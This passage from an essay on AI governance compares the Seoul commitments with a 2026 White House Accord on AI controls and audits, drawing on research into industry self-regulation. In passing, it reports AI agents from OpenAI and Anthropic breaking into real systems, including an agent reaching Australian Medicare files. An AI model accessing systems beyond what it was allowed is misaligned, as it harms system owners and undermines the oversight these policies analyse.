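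A better test came on 29 September 2026, when Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, all Seoul signatories. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The one-page Accord is voluntary, like the Seoul text, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its core is four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length.

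| | Paragraph VI | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Whatever adherence to I–V requires | "Robust internal controls" in training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to systems |
| Check inside the company | Roles and responsibilities, unspecified | An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed |
| Check from outside | None | An independent external auditor or evaluator |
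| Board | Not mentioned | An independent committee that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors |
| Resources | "Sufficient" | Not mentioned in any layer |
| Limits on release | Thresholds, through II and IV | Not mentioned in any layer |

The Accord is much more precise about who checks whom. Elm, the invented company that appears to comply with paragraph VI with no outside check or board involvement, would fail the Accord's last two layers. The Accord also restores the word "robust" and the outside verification that the Seoul drafters dropped from the UK guide's line on accountability. It is weaker on stopping a release, because a company could satisfy all four layers with a committee that reads every report and never blocks anything. It also doesn't settle Cedar's problem, because directors whom the chief executive can replace may be independent in name only.

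One clause, which concerns results rather than structure, says companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this clause to incidents at the signers themselves. OpenAI's agent reached the Australian Medicare files three months before the signing. If it had done so afterwards, the company would have found it hard to dispute a breach, whereas under paragraph VI a critic has to argue about whether monitoring was adequate. Australia's complaint about late notice would still be hard to make, because none of the layers covers notifying a system's owner.

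Six companies that had signed the loosely worded text also accepted a stricter one, which is evidence against the claim that stricter wording reduces the number of signatories. Meta signed the stricter text even though it had refused the EU Code, citing legal uncertainty, and the Code has a similar structure of internal checks, audits and board oversight. Companies may object less to rules about how they organise themselves than to a regulator's power to enforce them.

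This is not a clean test, however. By September 2026 several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real systems, and some industry leaders were calling for slower development, so companies were under much more pressure than the sixteen at Seoul had been. The Accord was also attractive because it was the lighter alternative to regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes it as part of an approach that the president called corporate "self-policing". The Accord's wording is tighter than Seoul's, but it has fewer signers, all of them American. Fourteen of the twenty Seoul signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon, have not signed it, although the White House may never have asked most of them.

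Stricter wording in 2024 might well have led a few companies not to sign the Seoul commitments. The drafters could have tried two tiers, with an outside audit and a board committee required only of companies willing to accept them. The public record contains no sign that they did.

### How the words get their content

Yoshua Bengio, who expected regulation to accompany the Seoul commitments, called them "an important step forward in establishing an international governance regime" (quoted in Tech Monitor). On this view, the loose wording is a starting point that others will make more specific.

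The Accord shows how quickly that can happen. On 3 December 2026, just over nine weeks after the signing, a federal task force met the companies to set deadlines. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance by the same January date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The White House listed SpaceX among the companies at the meeting, whereas the September reports had listed xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. When Reuters published its report on 4 December, none of the deadlines had passed, so it was too early to tell whether the companies would meet them.

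Paragraph VI still has no dates after two and a half years. The obvious difference is that the administration set up a body that could reconvene the Accord's signers, and no government did this for Seoul. Companies have filled in some of the content through their safety frameworks, and the EU and California have passed laws on the same subject, but none of this establishes what paragraph VI requires of signatories.

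Companies may also interpret loose wording in whatever way makes compliance easiest to show. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. *Organizations and Law*, a summary of her work by the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that the Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a national survey of 346 organisations to trace when each one created an equal-opportunity office or adopted written rules against discrimination. These spread in the decades after the Act, and organisations closest to government, such as public agencies and federal contractors, tended to act first. She argued that the offices and rules were visible symbols of compliance, which employers could create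 without giving up much managerial control. She thought employers were most likely to respond this way where a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is weakly enforced. Paragraph VI is not law, but it has all three features.

Her data show that organisations created the offices, but not that the offices were ineffective, because she did not measure discrimination. Her earlier study of 52 organisations, *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), gives a more hopeful picture of loose norms. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary treatment of staff look illegitimate, which helped spread fair workplace procedures to matters well beyond discrimination.

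For *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 and compared the diversity of their managers before and after they adopted various programmes. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers had the least effect. Making someone responsible, through a staff post, a committee or a plan with goals, had the most, and it made the other programmes work better. This is the best evidence for the part of paragraph VI on "assigning roles, responsibilities". But these employers had to report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government every year, so the person responsible had a number to improve and someone outside could see it.

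### Responsible Care

The chemical industry is the closest test of a promise with no outside check. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical industry responded with the Responsible Care programme, which the main American trade association adopted in 1988 and made a condition of membership. Members signed general principles and six codes of practice. The pollution code began with a commitment by senior management, through policy, communications and resources, to keep reducing releases. This commitment is similar to paragraph VI. Members assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel anyone for falling short.

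Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the annual reports that American plants must file on their releases of listed toxic chemicals, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's total with the amount they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. Members were dirtier than average for their size and sector, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members.

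Members were not a random sample, so part of the gap could reflect what kind of company joined. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and got a similar result, estimating that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

The same two researchers found that the programme did reduce accidents at members' plants, by roughly two-thirds. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If that is right, a loose promise works best when it draws a company's attention to its own interests. For an AI developer, such a promise would do more to protect unreleased model weights, which are valuable to the company,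 than to increase testing for misuse that would mainly hurt strangers.

Members seem to have gained from the programme in any case. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the share prices of the others.

In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification, in which an independent auditor examined each member's management system, at headquarters and at a sample of sites, every three years. Members also had to report on a common set of measures. Companies could no longer pass by assessing themselves. But a certificate confirms that a company has a working system for managing pollution, not that it pollutes less. The association points to large falls in members' emissions since 1988, but emissions were falling across the industry anyway. The evidence that certification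 helped is much weaker than the evidence that the programme failed to help before certification was required.

It also matters who chooses the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings retaken. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more honestly, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. Business Standard notes that the White House Accord has no common auditor or shared testing method, so each signer can apparently pick its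 own. The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, and a shared rule on who appoints the auditors would be a useful place to start.

### Inspectors from rival power stations

American nuclear operators have enforced general standards without writing them as exact rules. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Many team members are experienced staff on loan from other operators. They observe the control room, interview people and compare what they see with broad objectives for good operation. The institute then grades the plant, and the industry's chief executives learn privately how their plants compare.

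A phrase such as "good operation" becomes fairly definite when people who run reactors apply it to a hundred of them. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a reactor runs, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the early 1990s. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its requirements in those years, so the institute can't take credit for the whole decline.

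*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) attributes the system's success to operators' belief, after Three Mile Island, that one more serious accident anywhere could finish the whole industry. The law also makes them share the cost of an accident. If it exceeds the operator's own insurance, every other operator must contribute, currently more than $150 million per reactor. Peer pressure still had limits. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. With the plant earning nothing, the directors of the utility had much more reason to listen when the institute's president then brought them his criticisms, and the utility's chief executive soon left.

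AI companies are in a partly similar position. The hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed led to an Accord that also covers Google, Meta and Nvidia, so one company's failure evidently can bring demands on the others. But no law makes Google pay for damage that an OpenAI model causes. Power companies in the 1980s mostly served separate regions and could lend each other engineers without losing customers, whereas an evaluator on loan from Anthropic to OpenAI would see information useful to a competitor. Companies also don't need a license from an American regulator to train or release a frontier model, so an institute for AI could not count on anyone to do what the Commission did at Peach Bottom. Using inspectors without ties to any developer would address the rivalry, but not the lack of a regulator or of shared liability.

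### When companies follow through

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when companies keep promises to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to police themselves under a federal scheme that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations, and Short and Toffel looked at which of these plants improved their compliance.

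Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on a company's own sense of what is right but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

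The finding about threats is the best empirical support for an approach like Seoul's. The signatories were not threatened with a penalty, so the finding suggests their promises should be more sincere than those a company makes to avoid a penalty. The Accord's signers had more reason to fear regulation, so they may have had weaker motives for signing their more tightly worded text.

The Seoul signatories lacked the surveillance that helped Short and Toffel's plants keep their promises to police themselves. The EU AI Act and SB 53 now provide some surveillance of the companies they cover, so paragraph VI may have part of the same backing for those companies. The comparison is only partial, because the Clean Air Act set detailed legal limits, so the plants knew what counted as a violation. A signatory checking whether its resources are sufficient still has to decide that for itself.
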